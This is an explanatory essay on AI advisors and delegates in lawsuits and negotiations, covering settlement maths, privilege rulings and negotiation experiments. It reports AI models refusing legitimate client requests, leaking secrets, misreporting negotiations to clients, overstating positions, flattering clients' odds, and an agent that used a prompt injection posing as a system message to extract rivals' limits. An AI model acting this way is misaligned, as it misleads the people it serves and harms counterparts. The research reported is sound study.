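If both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, any settlement between $35,000 and $65,000 leaves both better off than a trial. If the plaintiff puts it at 70% and the defendant at 30%, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will offer at most $45,000. They go to trial and together spend $30,000 that a settlement would have saved. If both start at 50%, a shift of a little more than 15 points by each side's advisor in its client's favor is enough to prevent a settlement.

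The last two rows show that sycophancy doesn't always prevent a deal. When only the plaintiff is overconfident, putting its chance of winning at 70% while the defendant puts it at 50%, the suit can still settle. If the parties split the difference between their limits, the plaintiff gets $60,000 instead of $50,000. Each side may therefore gain from being overconfident about its own case, though the talks would fail if both were. In the last row, the two advisors share the same error and both sides overrate the claim equally, which raises the settlement amount but leaves as much room for a deal as before.

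When litigation is cheaper, smaller disagreements about the likely outcome can prevent settlement. If AI halved each side's trial costs to $7,500 in a $100,000 claim, the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning could differ by at most 15 percentage points, down from 30, for a deal to remain possible. A plaintiff who estimated that chance at 60% and a defendant who estimated it at 40% could have settled before. Now the plaintiff would accept no less than $52,500, and the defendant would pay no more than $47,500. A plaintiff who represents himself with a free chatbot saves even less by settling, unless he counts his own time as a cost.

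Where the loser pays both sides' costs, as usually happens in English civil courts, the largest gap that still allows settlement is also smaller. The parties disagree about who will pay the $30,000 in costs as well as about the $100,000, so the effective stake is $130,000. Talks fail once the gap exceeds about 23 percentage points (30/130).

The condition shows only whether an acceptable price exists. The parties may still fail to agree on one because they bluff, as when the van's seller holds out for too much. The condition also assumes that they care only about average results. A plaintiff who dreads the uncertainty of a trial would accept less, which widens the range of possible deals.

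The failure rates from the paired tests can't be used directly in this formula, because a verdict on who was at fault isn't a probability of winning in court. A direct test would give a model the plaintiff's account of a lawsuit in one conversation and the defendant's account in another, and ask both times for the plaintiff's chance of winning. If the clients believed the model, the difference between the two answers would be the gap that sycophancy adds.

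### Self-serving bias without AI

Litigants were overconfident long before chatbots existed. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of participants negotiate over a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same file, then privately guessed what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

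Participants who knew their role before reading the file guessed in their own favor, with "plaintiffs" predicting much higher awards than "defendants". About 28% of these pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their role only after reading, the gap was much smaller and about 6% failed to settle. The evidence was identical, so the difference came from participants knowing their role as they read. This *self-serving bias* produces the kind of disagreement that the settlement condition describes.

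A client has usually formed a biased reading of the evidence before he consults an advisor. The account he types into the chat reflects that bias, and a sycophantic model bases its legal analysis on that account. He may become more confident even though the model has added no new evidence.

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case before negotiating may make settlement more likely. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), a later experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, the impasse rate was about 4% when participants did this and about 35% when they did not. A client can ask an AI advisor for such a list, which may well include weaknesses he would rather overlook. In *ELEPHANT*, asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives also made it less likely to accept the user's framing. But a chatbot's list may not work as well as one that people write themselves, since writing it may be what changes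 their minds.

### What lawyers report

Lawyers say they already see the effects in settlement talks. Attorneys interviewed by Law360 in November 2026 blamed clients' use of AI for unrealistic expectations about claims and for inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and said clients now second-guess their lawyers more often. In the settlement condition, the first two problems raise a plaintiff's estimate or lower a defendant's, and the second-guessing makes it harder for the lawyer to correct that estimate.

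*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) also reports that some clients of an Ohio law firm announced the outcome they expected based on AI advice, even when that advice contradicted the firm's. Samanth Kompa, an employment lawyer in Ontario, described clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers because of AI advice. Both firms now address AI use in the letters that set out their terms with clients.

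In England, much of the criticism is about AI advice to people without lawyers. Richard Dawson, who advises law firm leaders on AI, told the Law Gazette that a badly governed public model never tells them that a claim has no merit. "Never" is too strong for the main apps, at least outside the law, since all four apps in Klem and Peters's test faulted at least one of the two parties in more than half of the pairs. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos expects many more civil claims because people can now use AI to create them for free.

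These reports come from people who see the problem up close, but they don't measure it. A lawyer remembers the client who confronted her with a chatbot's answer, but never meets people who decided not to sue after consulting one. Lawyers also compete with chatbots to advise clients, which may bias their reports. And clients had unrealistic expectations before chatbots existed, from friends, television and their own sense of grievance. To show that AI has made settlement harder, researchers would need to compare settlement rates in similar cases with and without AI advice.

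### The case for a shared and candid prediction

The settlement condition also suggests that more suits should settle if both sides consulted the same candid predictor, because their estimates should move toward the same number.

The parties wouldn't have to trust the predictor completely. Suppose the plaintiff starts at 70% and the defendant at 30%, and both hear a prediction of 50%. If each gives the prediction a quarter of the weight and their own estimate the rest, they move to 65% and 35%, and a deal at $50,000 becomes possible. If they give it more weight, they have a range of prices to choose from. In general, if both give the prediction a weight w, the gap between their estimates shrinks from p − d to (1 − w)(p − d).

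The predicted number no longer appears in that expression, so a shared prediction narrows the gap by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. A wrong prediction does, however, move the settlement price in favor of one side. For example, a predictor that regularly undervalued workers' claims could help settle many cases and still harm workers.

*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) describes a field experiment that tested the idea on live cases in Mexico's largest labor court. Giving the parties personalized predictions of how their case would end doubled the settlement rate and shortened the average case. Sadka and colleagues say the rate "nearly" doubled in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the lawyers' reports because it compares real cases with and without the information.

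However, the predictions worked only when the worker was present to receive them. Sadka and colleagues found signs that the interests of plaintiffs and their private lawyers diverged, so information given to a lawyer may not have reached the client or changed the client's decision. A chatbot avoids this obstacle because the client reads its answer directly, but this also means a flattering answer can reach the client before a lawyer can correct it.

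The Mexican predictions also differed from what a chatbot usually provides because they came from one source and weren't based on one-sided accounts that each party gave in private. Two litigants who separately consult the same model have a common predictor only if its answers don't depend on who is asking, and the paired tests show that they often do. The litigants could reduce the difference between their predictions by entering the same agreed summary of the case, or by having one neutral AI make the prediction for both. A client acting alone can at least describe the other side's best evidence as fully as his own and ask for the chance that "the plaintiff" will win, without saying which side he is on.

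Even a perfectly candid model can't remove a disagreement that comes from private information. If the plaintiff knows of a witness whom the defendant has never heard of, the two sides' advisors should give different estimates of her chance of winning. The parties will then agree on the odds only if the plaintiff reveals the witness, and she may prefer to surprise the defendant at trial.

The timing of the advice may also matter. In a second part of the Mexican study, the researchers reached workers who had not yet contacted a lawyer, and more of the disputes settled without a suit. Robert reports that more clients now consult a chatbot at this stage. A chatbot that gives a weak claim a 70% chance of winning, rather than 30%, could lead to a lawsuit that both sides might otherwise have avoided.

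## Loyalty and confidentiality when one model serves opponents

A lawyer generally can't act for both sides of a dispute. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer to represent one current client against another unless both give informed consent in writing. If one client is suing the other in the same case, even consent isn't enough. The ban usually extends to the whole firm, so a lawyer can't avoid it by passing one client to a colleague. Rules for real estate agents are looser. Many American states let one agent act for both the buyer and the seller if they agree in writing, while a few forbid it.

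The rule against lawyers representing both sides of a dispute would, if applied to AI, stop ChatGPT from advising both a husband and wife in their divorce. But the rule is based on human limitations, and a model doesn't have all of those limitations.

### Divided effort and shared secrets

A lawyer with opposing clients may serve one of them less well. She might drop a harsh argument against the van's buyer because he pays her too, or spend the week on his case and neglect the seller's. Separate conversations largely remove this problem for an AI model. The seller's advisor has no record that the buyer is also a customer, so it can't go easy on him for that reason, and its work for the seller doesn't reduce the work another copy can do for the buyer.

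A lawyer also can't forget what she has heard. If the buyer has told her he would pay $11,000, she can't honestly advise the seller to accept $9,500, and she can't explain why without betraying the buyer. The seller's AI advisor doesn't face this dilemma because the buyer's limit never appears in its conversation.

The separation can break down, however. Some products carry details from earlier chats into new ones, so spouses who share an account might each get advice that draws on what the other said in confidence. A company may also train later models on users' conversations, and one of those models might reproduce a detail from them, though probably after the van had been sold. Such a leak would matter more in a lawsuit that lasts for years or a supply contract that comes up for renewal. The company also holds both sides' conversations, much as a law firm would hold both clients' files,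 so both sides depend on its security and staff.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, loyalty means that all the benefits of the agent's work go to the client. One model could meet that standard for two opponents as long as it serves only the client in each conversation. It can fall short by revealing a client's secrets, by favoring an agreement over the client's interest, or by serving the company that supplies the AI.

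### What a delegate gives away

A delegate can reveal its client's reservation price without stating it. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) measured how closely an outsider could estimate that price from the delegate's conversation with a seller. The delegates shopped for wireless headphones from an AI seller that stocked five pairs, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played every role.

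Half of the delegates received one of six budgets between $50 and $500, with strict instructions to keep it secret. The other half received only a description of the client, such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants strong noise cancellation. The researchers had matched each description to one of the same six budgets but didn't tell the delegate which one. After a conversation of up to four rounds, another copy of the model read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. The main experiment had 720 conversations, 60 for each combination of budget and type of instruction.

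Without descriptions, the secret budgets stayed fairly well hidden. The estimates rose by only about $21 for each extra $100 in the budget and were off by an average of $92. With descriptions, they rose by about $100 for each extra $100 and were off by an average of $48. The table gives the average estimates for delegates with descriptions, along with two further tests.

| Price matched to the description | Estimate | Estimate after removing personal details from the transcript | Estimate when the description had no words about money |
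|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 |

Removing clients' jobs, hobbies and possessions from the transcripts made little difference, because the delegates' shopping behavior was revealing enough. A delegate for a student with little money deliberated over a $40 difference between two pairs. Delegates for an audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to the most expensive pair. Descriptions without words such as "budget" or "afford" revealed somewhat less, mainly at $50 and $300.

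The clients were invented, so the experiment shows that a model could recover the prices the researchers had in mind, not that it could work out what a real consultant would pay. The estimates also depended on the prices mentioned in the conversation. With all dollar amounts removed, the model still ranked the six types of buyer correctly, but it put the audiophile's limit at $1,390. One model both produced and read the conversations, so the results may be most relevant when both sides use the same model. A different model might be worse at reading a delegate's habits, but Alavi and Nozari didn't test this.

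They conclude that instructions can't prevent this kind of leak, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the delegates with descriptions weren't instructed to keep anything secret. It does suggest that the van's buyer should give a delegate a confidential figure and a list of the features he needs rather than an account of his life. If he uses an advisor instead, he writes to the seller himself and can leave out a revealing question, although he may not notice that it is revealing.

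Delegates also disclose secrets more directly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, report that GPT-5.5 revealed a client's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. They score a reply by how much of the client's exploitable information a counterpart could recover from it:

L = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the importance of secret i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how fully the reply reveals it, from 0 to 1. Suppose the van's buyer has three secrets: his $11,000 limit (weight 3), the job he starts on Monday (weight 2) and the $800 he would save in rental fees (weight 1). A reply that states only the limit scores 3/6, or 50%. A reply that hints at a deadline, revealing two-thirds of the Monday secret, scores about 22%. A small Llama model with no special training scored 37% on average.

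An AI that refused every request would keep its client's secrets but be useless. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models, each representing a client in conversation with another AI whose interests might conflict with the client's. A model could fail by revealing a secret, giving in to pressure or refusing a legitimate request, including one from its own client. Nine models failed in less than 20% of conversations. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. These three rarely leaked anything, so they would have ranked among the most loyal in a test of secrecy alone.

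Some refusals happened because the model mistook its client for the counterpart. In a separate test of 12 conversations, models under strict loyalty instructions made this mistake in nine. Labeling each message with its sender reduced the number to three. An advisor's client can help in a similar way by clearly marking which text comes from the other side.

Li and Shi argue that the trade-off between leaks and excessive refusals is structural, since none of their training methods reduced both to a low level. Huang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. Their training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in small models (about eight billion parameters) and improved performance on the client's task by up to 11 points. Task performance isn't the same measure as refusals, but the results suggest that an AI can keep secrets without becoming much less useful.

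### Agreement at the client's expense

An AI can keep every secret and still push its client into a poor deal. It might accept an offer too early, or tell the client that the counterpart won't change its position when the counterpart hasn't said so.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how an AI's conduct changes when its client takes part in the negotiation. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with the same model on both sides of each negotiation. In half of them, neither side had a client present, and each AI received its client's preferences in writing. In the other half, one side's AI made offers itself, as a delegate would, but it could consult its client privately and needed the client's consent to the final deal, as an advisor would. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, played the client.

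Further tests limited the client's role. A passive client answered every message with a neutral reply such as "I'll leave it to you". Another client gave real guidance at the start and was passive afterward. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether each AI had misbehaved.

| The client's part | Change in the client's payout | Misconduct toward the client | Misconduct toward the counterpart |
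|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Guidance at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full participation | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

A client who took part fully did better, mostly because the AI haggled harder, tending to open with more ambitious offers and concede in smaller steps. The gain was about 36% in a game about a single price. It wasn't significant in two games where the parties divided several kinds of items, so the AI didn't seem to find better trades. Harder haggling can't benefit both parties when they are only dividing a fixed surplus, so much of this advantage would probably disappear if both clients took part.

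Most misconduct toward the client involved false or incomplete reports about the negotiation. In one game, an AI urged its client to accept a deal because the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another told its client that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the counterpart's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". The rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

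The AIs also overstated their clients' positions to the counterpart. One client described a figure as a strong target rather than a hard minimum, but the AI told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such overstatements appeared in 17% of negotiations with a client present and 3% of those without one. They may look like loyalty, but they barely improved the client's payout, and the other kinds of misconduct didn't improve it at all.

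The comparison has some limits. An AI can't mislead a client who isn't there, so the 14.3% has no baseline. With a client present, the AI also had to ask for his preferences rather than read them in its instructions. These negotiations lasted longer too, which gave the AI more chances to misbehave, but length explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct toward the counterpart. Real clients might behave differently from a simulated one. Still, a client who approves every deal isn't fully protected if the AI controls what he knows about the talks, whereas a client who uses the AI only as an advisor reads the counterpart's messages himself and can check what the AI tells him about them.

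### Whose instructions count

An AI doesn't always represent the person typing to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and web pages have no authority by default. If the van's buyer pastes in an email from the seller containing the sentence "Advise him to accept today", his advisor should treat that sentence as information about what the seller wants, not as an order.

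A counterpart who types directly into the other side's chatbot is a user to the model, so his instructions carry some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, and a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell him one for $1. The model should refuse, since the developer's instructions outrank the customer's. *AI Agents and the Law* points out that such an assistant represents the seller. A customer who asks it whether the price is fair is asking the seller's representative, even if the same model runs the chatbot on his own phone.

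The ranking also affects whether the AI serves its provider. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. If a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, for example, the model should say so if the free plan is enough. But a developer may favor its own business. In one OpenAI example, a store's assistant steers customers toward the store's products. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale could instruct its built-in advisors to encourage both buyer and seller to close the deal. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that secret company instructions that conflict with the user's could violate the duty of loyalty the law imposes on human agents. Estate agents paid by commission also have an incentive to close deals, but their clients usually know this, whereas users often can't see a developer's instructions.

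Under OpenAI's rules, models interpreting instructions should consider the likely goals of third parties, including the counterpart, as well as those of users and developers. An AI acting autonomously may not deceive anyone unless its instructions explicitly authorize it, so the van seller's delegate shouldn't invent a rival bidder on its own initiative. A client could apparently authorize a bluff, although the models must also obey the law, which limits lying in business deals.

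OpenAI has since revised the document. Its summary of the August 2026 update, in the *Model Release Notes*, mentions teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of a model's abilities, but not negotiation. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

Anthropic's experience suggests that honesty toward others can conflict with skill in negotiating for a client. Li and Shi, citing the company's report on Claude Opus 4.8, write that Anthropic had trained the model's predecessor in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Leaving it out made Opus 4.8 more honest, but also easier to scam and "less able to negotiate good deals". A client who wants the toughest delegate may therefore get one that is also less honest with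 him.

### When the other side obtains the conversation

Even if an AI is perfectly loyal to its user, the opponent may still be able to obtain their conversations through discovery, as happened in Cheryl New's custody case. In the United States, whether a litigant can withhold these conversations depends mainly on two protections. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The *work product* doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, so that one side can't simply take the other's work.

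In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff found that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. He had lawyers, but they hadn't told him to do this. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when it searched his home, and his lawyers tried to keep prosecutors from reading them.

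Rakoff rejected the claim of privilege on three grounds:

- Claude isn't a lawyer, which alone was enough to defeat the claim.
- The exchanges weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs, and to disclose data to third parties, including in connection with litigation.
- Heppner didn't use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers maintained that he had meant to discuss the results with them. But since he had acted on his own initiative, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

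The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. He had also typed in information he had learned from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that he had waived any privilege over it by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect a lawyer's thinking, but no lawyer had asked for these documents and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have counted as their agent, and the privilege could then have covered the exchanges.

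A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco* on the same day that Rakoff announced his decision in court, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. *Warner* was a civil case, and it concerned a party who represented herself and had used ChatGPT (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

That difference probably matters a great deal. A self-represented litigant does the work that a lawyer would otherwise do, so protecting her preparation fits the purpose of the doctrine even as Rakoff describes it. The federal rules for civil cases also protect material that a party prepares for litigation, not only material from a lawyer. Oddly, under the two rulings, someone who consults a chatbot without telling her lawyer may have less protection than someone who has no lawyer.

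The tool's terms matter too, but more for privilege than for work product. Sharing a confidential communication with almost any outsider can destroy the privilege. Work product usually loses its protection only when someone discloses it to the opponent or makes it likely that the opponent will get it. A contract that forbids the AI company to train on conversations or disclose them would weaken Rakoff's argument about confidentiality, but the chatbot still wouldn't be a lawyer. Washington Legal Foundation says the questions *Heppner* left open include the effect of a private tool or a different privacy policy, a lawyer's own use of AI, and a client's use of AI at a lawyer's direction.

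Commentators disagree about whether Rakoff was right. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and a threat to the access to legal services that AI can provide. By its logic, they argue, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose his privilege. The comparison is a strong objection to treating every AI company as an outsider that destroys confidentiality, but it is weaker on the facts of the case. A translator passes on what the client and lawyer say to each other, while Heppner used Claude to develop a defense strategy without his lawyers. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the NDNY-FCBA, a federal bar association in New York, argues that Rakoff seems to have been right about privilege. Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges needn't follow either. Rakoff himself declined to follow an earlier decision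 from his own district that had extended work product protection to material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

Candid preparation for settling a lawsuit can create a record that helps the other side. Asking a chatbot to list the weaknesses in her case may help a plaintiff settle, but the defendant could use that list against her. If she adds that she would accept $50,000, the conversation also contains her reservation price. Deleting it once a dispute has begun may count as destroying evidence. She would be safer asking her lawyer whether to use AI, and if so, which tool and for what. But clients who use a free chatbot to second-guess their lawyers, as many now do according to the attorneys Law360 interviewed, are unlikely to ask first.

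## Writing instructions for a negotiating AI

A client with a loyal AI still has to decide how tough to make its instructions. The van's seller could tell her delegate to hold out for $10,500 or to accept any reasonable price. The better choice depends on what the buyer tells his delegate, and normally neither client can see the other's instructions.

### Tying an agent's hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose the seller could make it impossible for herself to sell below $10,500, and the buyer knew it. Waiting would not get him a lower price, and $10,500 still saves him $500 compared with the other van, so he should pay it. She would get $2,500 of the $3,000 surplus because she gave up the option of accepting less.

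Hiring an agent is one way to do this. An owner who haggles in person can always change her mind, and the buyer knows it. If she goes abroad and leaves the sale to a friend with fixed orders and no way to reach her, the friend can truthfully say he has no authority to take less. Economists call it *strategic delegation* when someone chooses an agent, or the agent's orders, for the effect on the other side.

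The tactic works only if the orders bind the agent and the buyer learns of them before he commits himself. It also fails if he can do the same. If his agent has strict orders to pay no more than $8,500, the two agents can't make a deal, and their clients lose the whole surplus.

An AI delegate doesn't get tired or embarrassed, which may help it hold a position, but its client can't easily prove what its instructions are. The counterpart sees only the delegate's messages, and a model can write "my client won't go below $10,500" whether or not its instructions contain that figure. Some of the delegates that Pan and colleagues studied overstated their clients' positions in this way. The client can also rewrite the instructions at any time. The supplier programs on Holland's procurement platform come closer to a real commitment because they apply fixed pricing rules, and a buyer who deals with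 one repeatedly can learn that it sticks to them.

An advisor doesn't commit its client to anything. A seller whose advisor recommends holding out for $10,500 can still take $9,000 when the buyer starts to leave.

### Hard against moderate

When neither side can show its instructions, each client has to choose without knowing what the other chose. Suppose the van's seller and buyer each instruct a delegate to be either hard or moderate. A hard delegate insists on a price that gives its client $2,500 of the surplus ($10,500 for the seller or $8,500 for the buyer) and otherwise walks away. A moderate delegate proposes $9,500 but accepts the other side's price rather than lose the deal.

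| | Buyer moderate | Buyer hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller moderate** | $1,500 each | Seller $500, buyer $2,500 |
| **Seller hard** | Seller $2,500, buyer $500 | Nothing for either |

Each client does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. The seller gets $1,000 more by being hard than by being moderate if the buyer is moderate. If the buyer is hard, she gets $500 by being moderate and nothing by being hard. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

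An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. This game has two obvious ones, in which one client is hard and the other moderate, but nothing in the game determines which client gets the better role. There is also a third equilibrium that treats the two alike, in which each client is hard with some probability q. If the buyer is hard with probability q, the seller's average gain is

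- 2,500(1 − q) if she is hard, and
- 1,500(1 − q) + 500q if she is moderate.

The two are equal when 1,000(1 − q) = 500q, which gives q = 2/3, so the seller has no reason to prefer either when the buyer is hard exactly two-thirds of the time. If he is hard less often, she does best to be hard every time, and if he is hard more often, she does best to be moderate every time. The same calculation applies to him.

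Both are then hard in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases, so about 44% of negotiations end in impasse. Each client gains $833 on average, compared with $1,500 if both were always moderate. They can't settle on being moderate, because each would then be tempted to switch to hard instructions and gain an extra $1,000. The outcome is the same even if no client chooses at random, as long as two-thirds of all clients write hard instructions, the rest write moderate ones, and they meet at random.

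The result depends on how much a hard delegate demands. If a hard delegate demands a share a of the surplus, and two moderate delegates split it equally, the equilibrium probability is q = 2a − 1. In the van example, a is 5/6. If hard delegates demanded only $2,000 of the $3,000, q would fall to 1/3, one negotiation in nine would fail, and each client would gain $1,333 on average. A larger demand leads more clients to be hard because it leaves less for a client who gives way.

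*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) makes the same point about AI agents in general. It treats designing an agent as a move in a game between the people these agents serve, and shows that the equilibria can be bad for everyone.

Both clients may ask the same model how tough to be. If the model assumes most counterparts are moderate, it will recommend being hard. That is good advice for a client whose counterpart has no AI help, but if both clients follow it, they lose the whole $3,000. Even a model that varied its recommendation in the right proportions would do harm if its two copies tended to give the same answer.

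| How the clients choose | Impasses | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always moderate | 0% | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Each hard two-thirds of the time, independently | 44% | $833 | $833 |
| Both get the same recommendation, which is hard two-thirds of the time | 67% | $500 | $500 |
| Both always hard | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| Seller always hard, buyer always moderate | 0% | $2,500 | $500 |

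A client who suspects that the counterpart received the same advice to be hard should be moderate and take the $500. But the counterpart may reason the same way, and then being hard would have been better. The copies in Ballestero's divergence task had the same difficulty when they tried to give different answers.

The model could avoid these failures by treating the two roles differently, for example by always telling sellers to be hard and buyers to be moderate. Neither client would then gain by ignoring the advice, but every buyer would get the worse deal. The model could instead base its advice on something both sides can see, such as whether the number on the van's advertisement is odd or even. If it told the seller to be hard and the buyer to be moderate when the number is odd, and the reverse when it is even, each side would average $1,500. There is no sign that any current model does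 this.

Models may also lean toward tough bargaining without being asked. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that the models fixed on the extremes of the range of possible deals, whatever their bargaining power, while people adapted to the situation. However, a negotiator who takes an extreme position may still be willing to move. The game exaggerates the danger because it allows only two kinds of instructions and doesn't let anyone change their mind. Most clients who write "start high" would rather concede than lose the sale, and with an advisor they can decide to concede at the last moment.

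### The MIT competition

The largest test of different instructions is the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues held in February 2025. It had 278 participants and 180,098 negotiations, according to the later version of the study. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair, for a total of 115,836 negotiations. The first version of the study gave a total of about 120,000, probably because it counted only the final round.

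Participants wrote one set of instructions that had to work in any role, whether buyer or seller, landlord or tenant. The organizers scored each agent on four things:

- how much value it claimed for itself;
- how much value the two sides created together, in the negotiations with several issues;
- how satisfied the counterpart was, according to a standard questionnaire that the counterpart's AI answered;
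- how few messages it needed.

Agents running on the same model got very different results. In the chair negotiation, the least successful agent claimed an average of $9.80 and the most successful $49.13, counting each impasse as zero. Luck can't explain much of the difference. Judging by the totals, each finalist negotiated 392 times in each scenario, and the organizers calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify the same winner consistently. But the van's seller negotiates only once or twice, so her result could be poor even if her instructions were good.

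To compare styles, the researchers had GPT-4.5 rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 on *warmth* and *dominance*. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. Instructions could score high on both. One researcher rated a fifth of the instructions by hand and largely agreed with the model's ratings.

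Warm agents reached deals more often, whether they were negotiating a price or several issues, and their counterparts were more satisfied. When warm agents reached a deal, they got a smaller share of the value, while dominant agents got a larger one. In the job and rental negotiations, warm agents still earned more points overall because they reached more deals.

An agent's average gain is the share of negotiations it closes multiplied by its average gain when it closes one. For example, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and gains $1,400 each time averages $1,120. A tougher agent that closes 60% and gains $1,700 each time averages $1,020. About a third of the negotiations in the final round ended in impasse, so agents could have gained a lot by closing more of them.

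MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called The Art of the Deal, which was told to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. Another entry, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport above all: "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and satisfying its counterparts.

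Therapist 2.0 also had instructions to bargain hard over money. It was to open with an extreme offer, never reveal its alternatives and use whatever the counterpart let slip. Before walking away, it had to make at least one creative offer that didn't involve money. An agent can be friendly in tone and still hard on price, so the competition's results on warmth don't show that a client should ask for less.

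The results also don't prove that warmth caused the extra deals. Participants chose their own style, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The effect may be weaker when one side badly needs the deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful.

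After the preliminary round, participants learned how their agents had performed compared with others. On average, the 157 who entered both rounds then made their instructions less warm and more dominant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have caused the shift, which resembles the temptation in the van game to switch from moderate to hard.

The rate of agreement also fell, from 75% for the table to 68% for the chair. The researchers attribute the lower rates in the final round to more complex scenarios, but the chair negotiation, like the table negotiation, was about a single price. Tougher instructions could be part of the reason, but the two scenarios may also have differed in how much room they left for a deal, so this comparison isn't enough to tell.

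### Extraction and preparation

Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, did so by tricking its counterparts into revealing their positions. It sent a message disguised as an instruction from the system running the negotiation, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". This is a prompt injection, because the other agent treated text from its opponent as an instruction.

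When a counterpart then offered worse terms than those it had already listed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" The question, which comes from the negotiation author Chris Voss, prompts the other side to reconsider without revealing that the agent knows its limit. If the van's buyer had tricked the seller's delegate into naming $8,000 as its final offer, he could have repeated the question until the price came down to that amount.

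The agent scored in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking. A client selling one van to a stranger might reasonably ignore that score, but a supplier who hopes to renew a contract every year couldn't, at least if a person reads the transcripts. The scores came from AI models, but when the researchers had a model rate 228 negotiations from a human participant's point of view, its ratings agreed fairly well with the participant's own (a correlation of 0.58). The competition had no repeat business, so it doesn't show how a dissatisfied counterpart would act in a later negotiation.

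The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation. According to MIT Sloan, its instructions made the model reason step by step before each negotiation, a technique called *chain-of-thought* prompting. Vaccaro and colleagues describe what is evidently the same entry in more detail. The instructions required it to

- clarify its role and rank its objectives;
- work out how much each issue was worth;
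- set a range of acceptable prices and a point at which to walk away;
- consider what the counterpart probably wanted and knew;
- compare several strategies and choose one.

They also told it to hide this analysis from the other side. The agent earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created. Only one other agent left its counterparts more satisfied.

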